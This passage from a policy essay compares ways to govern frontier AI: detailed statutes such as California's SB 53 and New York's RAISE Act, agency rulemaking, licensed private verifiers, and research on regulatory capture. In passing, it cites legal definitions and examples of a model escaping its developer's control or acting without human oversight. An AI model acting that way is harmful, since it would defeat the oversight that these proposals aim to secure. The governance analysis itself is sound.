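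Ball agrees with people who want detailed statutes that a legislature can't judge a ban until it has seen the definition. But he thinks good standards come from years of experience with a technology, and his own proposal relies on private governance.

### Credit and blame

The law professor David Schoenbrod made the accountability argument in *Power Without Responsibility* (1993). When Congress delegates, its members can claim credit for a popular goal and blame the agency for the costs of reaching it, so voters can't tell whom to punish. In the 1970s, Schoenbrod had worked as a lawyer for an environmental group, trying to force the Environmental Protection Agency to take lead out of gasoline. He concluded that delegation had done more to protect legislators from blame than to protect children from lead.

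The Clean Air Act of 1970 is a rough comparison. Congress left the regulation of lead in gasoline to the EPA, which didn't order the deepest cut until 1985. In the same law, Congress itself required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year. The industry missed that date, and the EPA and Congress postponed it several times, so the full standards applied only in the early 1980s. Putting the number in the statute didn't prevent delay, but it gave everyone a fixed target, and Congress had to vote in public to give the car makers more time. It also helped reduce lead, because most manufacturers met the standards with catalytic converters, which leaded gasoline ruins.

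Bull gives a current version of the argument in the Pacific Legal Foundation's 2025 report and credits it to Neomi Rao, a former law professor who is now a federal judge. This version adds a third benefit for legislators. When an agency enforces its rules harshly, they can intervene for well-connected constituents and collect campaign contributions in return. Bull concludes that Congress is able to write detailed statutes but unwilling to do so.

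Defenders of delegation reply that voters elect the President, who appoints the heads of agencies, and that anyone may comment on a draft rule. Bull finds this unconvincing because the White House reviews only a small share of the thousands of rules that agencies issue each year, and few people know that they can comment or have the expertise to do it well. The objection about White House review is weaker for AI, because a rule that could halt frontier training would almost certainly be reviewed, and the President would be clearly responsible for it.

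This argument is awkward for campaigners, because if delegation lets legislators hide a law's burdens, a broad mandate may be the only ban that can pass. Congress might vote for "no superintelligence" but reject a bill that named the products and data centers it would close. Schoenbrod would say that such a ban lacks real support. A campaigner could fairly answer that a weak law is better than none because a later Congress can strengthen it, but then the votes for it don't show much willingness to accept the burdens of a strict rule.

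Bull also asks for less detail than Hernandez does. Bull divides regulation into four steps: deciding to regulate, deciding how much, setting the technical standard, and enforcing it. Congress has to do the first two, but an agency may do the third. The model is an energy law that requires the Department of Energy to seek the greatest improvement in efficiency that is "technologically feasible and economically justified" and lists what the department must weigh, including the product's price and usefulness. An AI statute on this model would specify how much risk to accept and how to weigh it against the benefits, and let specialists set the number of operations.

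### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the clearest American example of putting the numbers in the statute. It doesn't ban building anything, but its definitions are much more exact than those in the campaigners' texts.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training. A developer of such a model is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,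 carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

Almost every phrase in that definition excludes something. If a model helped with 30 separate poisonings that killed two people each, 60 people would be dead, but no single incident would come close to the threshold. Legislators could have left out the words "single incident". A 2026 federal discussion draft does so, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of AI laws by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

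The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the definitions close to California's.

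| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $500 million | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Rulemaking | Almost none | Rules to carry out the Act |

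The states differ most on who can fill in or change the text later. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but only the legislature can change them, by passing a new law. New York gives an office in its Department of Financial Services power to write rules. FPF compares this with the federal draft, which would let the Commerce Department write rules to implement the law, such as when a change to a model is "substantial". Such a power is useful for settling how companies file reports and what the reports contain. It wouldn't normally let an agency change the 10^26 threshold, because an agency can't override a number that the legislature enacted.

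Both laws are less detailed about safety itself. A large developer must write and publish a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and what it does when a model reaches them, but neither statute sets the thresholds. The legislators specified exactly who must have a safety plan and left its contents to the companies. In that sense SB 53 also delegates, mainly to the developers it regulates.

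### Thresholds that go out of date

The 10^26 figure has lasted a long time for this field. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the high American thresholds to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure stayed in use in two state laws and in federal drafts.

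The revenue test has a different weakness. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, sell nothing, and train a model well above 10^26 operations. Under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it wouldn't have to write a safety framework. A company that planned to build superintelligence before selling any products would fit this description. Newsom raised a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. He said a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that are just as dangerous.

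Updating a statute isn't always slower than updating a rule. If California's Department of Technology recommends a change on January 1, 2027, the legislature can pass it by that autumn, and it would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. That year is about two months longer than the 300 days that the waiting periods alone can take in a major federal rulemaking. The comparison assumes that the legislature acts on the first recommendation, which is plausible in California, where the legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, but would be optimistic for Congress.

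Detail can also be wrong from the start. Bull describes a federal waste law in which Congress specified the design of landfills, including two or more liners and systems to collect liquid above and between them. The design proved impractical, and the EPA had to add to it at further expense. Bull thinks Congress should have required a system that prevented dangerous leaks and left the engineering to the agency. An AI law that named a particular safety test could fail in the same way once developers had trained their models to pass it.

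### Legislatures are lobbied too

The history of the state AI laws shows that industry influences legislation as well as agency rules, which advocates of detailed statutes sometimes overlook. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Newsom vetoed it after heavy opposition from industry, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes the shutdown requirement. Legislators added compulsory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. An early version of the RAISE Act also had compulsory audits, but they met fierce opposition and were dropped before the governor signed it. CSIS finds that the strictest bills failed and that the ones that became law mostly resemble what companies already do.

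This doesn't prove that lobbying decided the result, since many legislators may have preferred a modest law anyway. But campaigners who distrust regulators because companies can influence them have little reason to expect companies to have less influence over a legislature's text.

Supporters usually reply that the public can at least see when a requirement is dropped. California publishes each version of a bill, so anyone can check when legislators added the audit requirement and when they removed it, though the published versions don't identify who asked for the change. Advocates can also try again in other states, and Illinois legislators passed a bill with compulsory audits in 2026. A developer that defeats a requirement in one state may still have to comply with it under another state's law, unless Congress overrides that law.

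### Review dates and one-way limits

A legislature can keep a detailed statute current by including a sunset clause, which ends the law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Such clauses are uncommon in federal law, and Bull found them in only 4.8% of the statutes behind the major rules of 2014 and 2018. Bull wants more of them and points to Idaho, which let all its regulations expire and then restored the ones it still needed.

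A sunset is risky for a ban because supporters must win a vote to keep the ban, even if opponents lack the votes to repeal it. The 1994 assault weapons ban had a ten-year sunset, and it ended in September 2004 when Congress didn't renew it. A safer version would require the legislature to reconsider the threshold on a set date but keep the old one in force until it agreed on a replacement.

A legislature could also write changes to a threshold into the statute in advance. Congress did this for lead in children's products in 2008, when it set a limit of 600 parts per million that fell to 300 after a year and to 100 two years later, unless regulators found the last step infeasible. An AI statute could start with a threshold of 10^26 training operations and halve it each year, reaching 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. The schedule would be wrong if training methods improved much faster or slower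 than that, but probably less wrong than a fixed threshold.

The lead law also requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to review the limit at least every five years, and allows it only to lower the limit. In an AI law, the same arrangement would let a regulator lower the computation threshold when smaller models became dangerous, while a new administration that wanted looser rules would have to go to Congress. The drawback is that only Congress could fix a rule that was too strict. If models above the threshold turned out to be harmless and common, the regulator couldn't raise it to exempt them.

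A one-way limit also depends on who controls the definitions. The energy law that Bull admires forbids the Department of Energy to weaken an efficiency standard, and in 1992 Congress set the maximum flow of a showerhead at 2.5 gallons a minute. In 2020 the department kept that number but redefined "showerhead" so that each head in a multi-head fixture counted separately. A fixture with four heads could then use 10 gallons a minute. The next administration reversed the change in 2021, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the department to undo the reversal. An AI regulator that could decide which operations count as training could loosen a 10^26 limit in the same way. That is a good reason to define training computation in the statute, as SB 53 does.

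## The case for standards bodies and independent verifiers

The definition of a showerhead changed with each administration because a government department controlled it. Supporters of a third approach would take decisions about technical details like this away from both departments and legislatures. In one version, committees of engineers write standards that the law recognizes. In the other, the government licenses private verifiers, who compete to audit AI developers against goals set in law.

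### Standards written by engineers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915, after decades of deadly boiler explosions. The code included rules on how thick the steel should be and how to test it. States and cities made the code compulsory by referring to it in their laws. Legislators didn't have to understand metallurgy, and the engineers kept revising the code as they learned more. The EU's harmonised standards work in a similar way.

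Since 1995, Congress has told federal agencies to use private technical standards where practical, but this doesn't remove the delay in rulemaking. An agency that writes a private standard into a rule must name a particular edition, so a new edition binds nobody until the agency amends the rule. A statute could refer to whatever edition is current, but then a private committee could change the law without a vote, and some American courts have refused to allow that.

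The most developed proposal of this type for frontier AI comes from Google, itself a developer. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) recommends an organization that AI companies would fund and a federal agency would supervise. The agency could veto the organization's rules. The organization would draw on existing standards bodies, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. At first it would cover developers of models trained with 10^26 operations. Later it would replace that threshold with a test of what models can do, such as whether they can help someone make a biological weapon.

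Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar proposal in July 2026, modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that developers would at first volunteer their models for testing 30 days before release, and that the tests could become compulsory once they had proved effective. Kahn also describes FINRA's mixed record. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labeled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 should have had the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it isn't neutral, but it worked from public records of complaints and disciplinary cases.

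The boiler engineers also had an advantage that AI committees lack, because they could measure pressure and had many explosions to learn from. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews OpenAI's proposed federal framework and points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the measures with the companies. Khan warns that if industry writes the benchmarks under a neutral law, the result is "in effect, an industry regime", whoever formally publishes them.

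### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, are the main source of the licensed-verifier idea. An early version appeared in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), and they developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government sets outcomes, stated as numbers or broad principles, and licenses several private regulators. Each developer must hire one of them and may switch to another. The private regulators turn the outcomes into technical requirements and check that developers follow them. They compete on cost and efficiency but aren't supposed to compete on how much safety they deliver, because each must achieve the government's outcomes to keep its license.

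The government therefore has to know whether a private regulator is achieving those outcomes, and Hadfield and Clark accept that this takes technical expertise inside government. For a common harm such as car crashes, the government could soon tell from the statistics which regulators were lax. Statistics are much less useful for rare catastrophes. Suppose the government tolerates a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator allows 5%. The lax regulator still has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 90% for one that meets the target. The government would learn very little from a clean ten-year record, so it would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise the private regulators were supposed to supply.

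### Ball's proposal, step by step

Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version of this idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

1. A legislature creates a commission to license private governance bodies. In a federal version, its members might include the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, along with people whom Congress and the President appoint. Applicants must show technical skill and independence from industry, and the commission should license more than one.
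2. Each licensed body publishes its own technical standards for safety and security.
3. A developer can choose a body and apply for certification. The body then audits the developer once a year.
4. In return, the developer gains protection from tort claims, which are private lawsuits over injury or damage, when users cause harm by misusing its models. The protection doesn't cover the developer's own accidents, such as a model that escapes from a test and defrauds people. It also doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
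5. The private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards.
6. The commission periodically audits each private body and can revoke its license for negligence, for instance if it ignored violations. Every developer that the body certified then loses its protection.

Ball includes the last rule to stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier. If companies A and B both choose a lax one and B's model causes a disaster, A loses its protection too. Ball doesn't say whether A would also become liable for harm that happened while it was certified. If not, the rule would worry A less, because A could find another verifier and be exposed for only a few months.

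The commission might also find the penalty too harsh to use. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over its work for Enron, leaving only four large firms. When KPMG admitted three years later that it had helped clients evade taxes, prosecutors settled, partly because they feared the effects of losing another firm. An AI commission would face similar pressure if revoking one license exposed half the industry to lawsuits.

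Protection from lawsuits is central to the scheme. Ball thinks lawsuits are a bad way to govern AI development because judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, one accident at a time. He compares AI with electricity, where victims can sue a power company whose badly maintained lines start a fire, but not one whose customer used electricity to commit a crime. Legislators could offer less protection than he prefers, for example by limiting it to incidents with under $500 million in property damage.

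Ball revised the proposal in June 2026 in *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He now says governments could make certification compulsory for the largest developers, or buy AI only from certified developers. The post discloses that he had already agreed to join OpenAI. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he would build a team there to shape the company's frontier AI policy.

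### Why Ball distrusts a single regulator

Ball's objection to a central AI agency comes from public choice economics, which treats an agency as a group of people with their own incentives. Officials who deal with an industry every day and depend on it for information often come to share its views, even if nobody is corrupt. Ball worries at least as much about lobbies outside the AI industry. AI threatens the incomes of doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, and he expects them to press a central regulator for rules that slow it down. They might ask that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with professional work. Ball thinks these disputes are political and that legislatures should settle them in the open.

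His solution is to let the government commission license and investigate verifiers but give it no broad power to write rules. Developers could also leave a verifier that had become slow or expensive, which they can't do with an agency.

Events in 2026 gave him some support. In June the Trump administration withdrew public access to one Anthropic model and, it appeared, limited an OpenAI model to a small group of companies. Ball complains that nobody knew what standard a model had to meet for general release. CAISI might have written one, but officials had dismissed its new director within days, and Kahn reports that the next director left after about three months.

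But public choice reasoning also applies to private verifiers. They have salaries to pay and want to keep their customers, and developers can leave a verifier for being strict as well as for being slow. Ball accepts that competition is an imperfect remedy. Interest groups could also lobby the commission about whom to license.

### Fathom's argument against frozen rules

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the 2025 paper, turned his idea into model legislation. Fathom calls the licensed bodies independent verification organizations, the name most American bills now use. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, gave the main argument in a statement included in *What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. He said that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work" because AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law.

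Under the plan in Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the government decides how much risk is acceptable, with advice from the public. The verifiers write the technical criteria and must keep them up to date. If developers learned to train their models to pass a particular safety test, a verifier could replace the test within weeks.

This is a good argument against naming tests in a statute, but a weaker one against letting agencies set them, since agencies can revise their rules. Notice and comment slows agencies down, but it also gives outsiders a say. A verifier that can change its criteria in a month may not have to tell anyone except its customers, who would be the most likely to object to stricter criteria.

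Supporters also disagree about what a verifier should check. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written by a member of Fathom in the Washington Examiner, says verification should test the product, as a crash test does, rather than audit whether a company kept its promises. Ball would start with that kind of audit because he thinks leading developers are best placed to write good safety plans. He hopes the auditors will learn enough from the work to help write common standards after a few years. Until then, a developer could pass the audit by faithfully following a weak plan.

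### The credit-rating agencies before 2008

Under most of these plans, the developer chooses and pays the verifier. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw, because a verifier may lose customers if it gives them failing results. AI auditors share the concern. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says that a "pay-for-play business" will always look partial and needs an accreditor above it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation company, says it is currently "nearly impossible" to be a purely independent evaluator.

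The credit-rating agencies show how badly private verification can go wrong. Before 2008, a bank that bundled mortgages into bonds paid an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's to rate them. The Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognized these private, competing agencies, and many investors were allowed to buy only highly rated bonds. A bank that expected a low rating from one agency could go to another.

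The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83% of them. Some analysts knew that standards had slipped, including one at Standard & Poor's who wrote of a deal in 2007 that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it." The commission blamed pressure from the banks that paid for ratings and Moody's drive for market share, but also faulty computer models, too few staff and a lack of public oversight.

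Defenders of private verification can point out that the SEC had little control over the credit rating agencies. Congress gave it formal oversight only in 2006, and barred it from regulating their rating methods. An AI commission that could examine a verifier's methods might notice similar problems sooner. But supporters of private ratings had also expected the agencies to protect their reputations, and that did not prevent their failures before the 2008 financial crisis. The three largest agencies still issue more than 90% of American ratings, and the SEC has never revoked the registration of any of them.

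Other industries have had similar problems. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) describes a study of American projects that earn carbon credits by capturing methane from manure. The project developers chose and paid the auditors, who approved credits based on inflated assumptions. The Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's own employees to do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. As Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* recounts, Boeing withheld information about the plane, and two crashes killed 346 people.

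### Assigned auditors, common funds and liability

The best evidence that better incentives can help comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

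The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. Inspectors could also return to a chimney and measure it again, while an AI verifier's opinion that a developer has its models under control is much harder to check.

Reformers have had less success with the rating agencies. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system that would assign agencies to certain bonds, and to adopt it unless another approach was better. The SEC published a study in 2012 but never adopted the system, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Google's plan has a similar gap. The industry would fund the new organization jointly, but each developer could at first hire its own auditor. The developer would also have a chance to fix problems before the auditor finished the report, which would stay confidential.

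Liability for negligent audits gives a verifier a reason to refuse to issue an undeserved certificate, even when the customer wants one. Congress tried this in 2010 by ending a rule that shielded rating agencies from liability for ratings in official offering documents. The agencies then refused to let issuers include their ratings. SEC rules required those ratings for public sales of asset-backed bonds, so the market froze, and within days the SEC let issuers leave the ratings out. If the law made certification compulsory, a few AI verifiers could use the same tactic.

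*Both eyes open* (2023), a theoretical study of regulatory markets, finds that paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior can backfire, because companies adjust to how closely the regulators look. In the model, paying regulators regularly and withholding payment if they miss something they should have caught works better. No government has tested this on real AI auditors.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends more familiar protections from financial auditing, including public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to a client, and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. Ball suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules would help with personal conflicts, but the verifier itself would still depend on its customers'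 fees.

### A market with about five customers

That dependence would be severe because there are so few frontier developers. Khan counts roughly five and questions whether they justify a private audit market. Governments usually turn to private assessors when they have too much to check themselves, as the American government does with cloud computing services. Khan argues that with so few developers, government staff could do the assessments, probably sooner and with more independence. They would also be closer to the classified information that some tests require.

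If one verifier audited all five developers for equal fees, each would provide 20% of its audit income. With two verifiers, the average would be 40%. The international ethics code for accountants treats a publicly traded client that provides more than 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence, so even a verifier with no competitors would exceed that limit if these audits were its only business. A large accounting firm with many other clients could stay below the limit, but it would probably also want to sell AI companies its other services.

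Ball replies that private bodies can offer higher salaries, buy computing power quickly and experiment with new methods, such as continuous audits by AI. He also thinks foreign governments would trust private bodies more than an American agency. Khan accepts that the workload could grow as developers release more models and use more of them internally, and would consider a mix of public and private assessors. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* leaves open whether to have a single verifier or a competitive market.

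Demand for audits could also come from outside the frontier companies. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) quotes Miles Brundage, founder of the audit institute AVERI, who expects businesses that buy AI to ask for them. Hospitals and banks could support many more auditors than five developers can. But checking an insurer's chatbot does little to prepare an auditor to judge whether a frontier model could escape its developer's control. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* warns policymakers not to assume that enough qualified auditors will exist.

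### Insurers as verifiers

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money, so it has a reason to be strict. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* casts doubt on whether insurers know enough to do this. They can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such things.

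Insurance also works less well for the largest disasters. A $20 billion loss and a $2 trillion loss would both bankrupt an insurer with $20 billion, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between them.

### Developers who opt out

Anton Leicht broadly supports Ball's approach but raises the objection that matters most for a superintelligence ban. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, he argues that a developer on the verge of a world-changing system might not care about lawsuits, since it would expect the world to be very different by the time a case reached court. It could then leave the voluntary scheme just when oversight mattered most. The government would need its own experts in order to intervene, but it might have stopped funding them if private verifiers seemed to be handling the problem.

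If certification were compulsory, which Ball now accepts as an option, developers would lose the right to leave the scheme. This wouldn't be a ban, because verifiers can only check developers against a limit that someone has set. If the legislature set that limit at "no superintelligence" and left verifiers to define the term, developers could choose the verifier with the narrowest definition.

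## Whether industry prevails when regulators write the rules

A developer could choose a lenient verifier, but under a broad mandate it has to persuade the regulator it has. Many people expect it to succeed. The Roosevelt Institute's *I’m a Consumer Advocate. The Rulemaking Process Is Rigged* (2026) takes that view on behalf of consumers. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the largest technology companies to shape any AI rules, and so wants legislators to pass few new AI laws and let courts apply general ones, such as the law of fraud. Researchers have compared draft rules, comments and final rules for decades, and they disagree about how often industry gets the rules it wants.

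### A test for capture

A company influences a rule whenever the agency changes it in response to what the company says, and sometimes the company is right, for example when it points out that a draft counts the same training operations twice. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the word "capture" for regulation that an industry repeatedly and deliberately steers away from the public interest. They also set requirements for anyone who alleges it.

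1. Say what the public interest required, in a form that other people could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and took action that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the move.

A company's gain from a rule doesn't prove that industry captured the regulator, because nearly every rule leaves some company better off. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney wrote a letter advising a railroad president not to seek the repeal of federal railroad regulation, arguing that the commission in charge could be of great use to the railroads. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only Olney's prediction.

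*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the same book, describes another famous example of industry influence that looks weak on inspection. In 1927 federal regulators refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. Later writers blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Historical research found no evidence of improper pressure, and listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

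A test this demanding will miss some real capture, as Carpenter and Moss accept. Private conversations leave few records. Officials may also absorb an industry's outlook and sincerely favor it, which the book calls cultural capture. In that case, there may be no pressure to find. Failing to prove capture is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture, which makes a regulation less useful, from strong capture, which makes it worse than having no regulation. A rule might bring benefits worth 100 and cost 40. If industry influence destroys 30 of the benefits, the public is still 30 better off than with no rule, and the capture is weak. If it destroys 70, the public is 10 worse off than with no rule, and the capture is strong. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare. If so, the risk of capture is a reason to design AI rules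 carefully, but Dickinson's conclusion doesn't follow from that risk alone.

That reassurance may not apply to a ban on superintelligence. A pollution rule that falls a fifth short of its target still prevents most of the pollution it was meant to prevent. If a ban exempts one well-funded laboratory, however, it might do little more than protect that laboratory from competitors, although it could still delay superintelligence somewhat.

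### How often comments change rules

Marissa Golden found no general bias towards business in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998). Golden read the comments on 11 rules from three federal agencies and compared them with the final rules. Businesses were by far the most active commenters at two of the agencies, but they didn't reliably get what they asked for.

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from between 1994 and 2001. They compared what commenters wanted, such as more or less regulation, with how the rule changed. They found that business comments had an important influence on final rules, while other comments didn't. Business also had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

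Golden's sample was small enough to miss a moderate bias, so the larger study deserves more weight. But the rules it covered averaged only about 50 comments each, which suggests few people outside the affected industries were paying attention. A rule defining superintelligence would attract far more attention, at least when it was first written, but a later amendment about which operations count towards a threshold might not.

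The most lopsided results come from *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), which studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. Before the EPA published a draft, industry averaged 84 informal contacts with the agency per rule, and public interest groups averaged 0.7. Industry then supplied 81% of the comments, and public interest groups 4%. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, 83% of the changes between the draft and the final version weakened the rule.

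Industry clearly acted, and the rules clearly moved its way. But this doesn't satisfy the first part of the Carpenter and Moss test, because a weaker rule isn't always worse for the public. Some of the changes may have corrected mistakes, and an agency that expects objections may publish a draft stricter than the rule it plans to adopt. The count could also understate industry's influence, because comparing the draft with the final rule wouldn't show any effect the 84 early contacts had on the draft.

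More recent research makes the comment period look less decisive. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), Love found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no responsive change to the rule. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

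So a company cited throughout an agency's explanation may have won very little. But about a third of the citations did come with a change, and one changed threshold can matter more to a company than ten rejected requests. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies agreed to more than half of the requests for clearer wording, but to far fewer requests for a different policy.

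Fan and Yao tried to measure how the EPA responded to comments on individual requirements. They used software, including a language model, to split EPA rules into 12,243 obligations, such as a deadline or an emission limit, and to match these with about 70,000 comments. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. Much of this gap may reflect differences between rules. When obligations within the same rule were compared, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference.

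Only 5.6% of the obligations had a matching comment, and most of the revisions affected obligations that had none. The software checked only comments whose wording was reasonably similar to the obligation's, so it may have missed some matches. Even so, the EPA probably made many of the revisions for other reasons, such as White House review, the threat of a lawsuit or second thoughts among its staff. Private lobbying could be another reason, but the study had no data on it.

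### Campaigns by form letter

*Lost in the Flood?* (Steven Balla and colleagues, 2022) found that mass-comment campaigns, in which an organization persuades thousands of supporters to send the same letter, had little measurable effect on the EPA's final rules. A likely reason is that the letters contain little new information. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals mostly sent mass comments of this kind, while well-resourced groups sent huge comments that seemed designed for later lawsuits.

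Campaigns don't seem to work much better as political pressure. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* found little evidence that they make a lobbying coalition more successful. Coalitions did better when they mobilized more members of Congress, but those members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions. Judge-Lord's *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* found that activists changed how some policies dealt with environmental justice. But across 182 rulemakings, local community groups and tribal governments were among the least likely to get the changes they wanted.

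A movement whose main strength is numbers is at a serious disadvantage when an agency writes the rules. Suppose 200,000 people send the agency the same letter asking it to cover models trained with 10^25 operations or more, while one company argues for a threshold of 10^26 and attaches 80 pages of test results. The agency has one argument to answer from the 200,000 people and perhaps dozens from the company. It can answer all the letters in a paragraph, but it may lose in court if it ignores the company's arguments.

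The number of supporters a campaign has matters more in Congress than at an agency, because members need votes. Campaigners therefore have reason to get the most important thresholds into the statute while the public is paying attention. They could also ask members to watch the agency afterwards. In a study of forty rules, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups, while attention from the President didn't.

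A varied coalition may also help. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reports that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially from coalitions of different kinds of organizations. The groups behind the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, fit that description. To use this advantage in rulemaking, they would have to agree on a specific change to request.

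### Information capture and the Volcker Rule

In 2010 Wendy Wagner, a law professor and one of the researchers behind the air pollution study, called it "information capture" when someone gains control over a rule through the volume and complexity of technical material, without having to bribe or threaten officials. Agencies have to work through every detailed objection, because they may lose in court if they leave a significant one unanswered. Companies can afford to write far more of these objections than anyone else. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* blames the courts for this advantage, because judges enforce the duty to respond.

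The volume of company comments also keeps other people from taking part. If ten companies each submit 300 pages on the last day for comments, a public interest group has 3,000 pages to check. Two analysts who each read 50 pages a day would need 30 working days, and the comment period would be long over by then.

The Volcker Rule was a simple ban that was hard to turn into detailed rules. In 2010 Congress prohibited banks from proprietary trading, which means speculating with their own money, but allowed them to keep buying securities to meet customers' demand and to hedge their risks. A bank may hold the same bond for any of these reasons. Five agencies had to write rules to tell the reasons apart, and the banks had most of the trading data.

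In a 2013 article, law professor Kimberly Krawiec studied what happened before the agencies published a draft. Researchers can't usually see this stage, but the agencies had chosen to publish logs of their meetings about the new financial laws. Krawiec compared the logs with about 8,000 early public comments. Most of the comments were short form letters in favor of a strict rule. Banks and their trade associations sent long letters full of legal argument and data, and they and their lawyers also dominated the meetings. The comments alone would have shown overwhelming public support for a strict rule, but little of the contact between regulators and industry.

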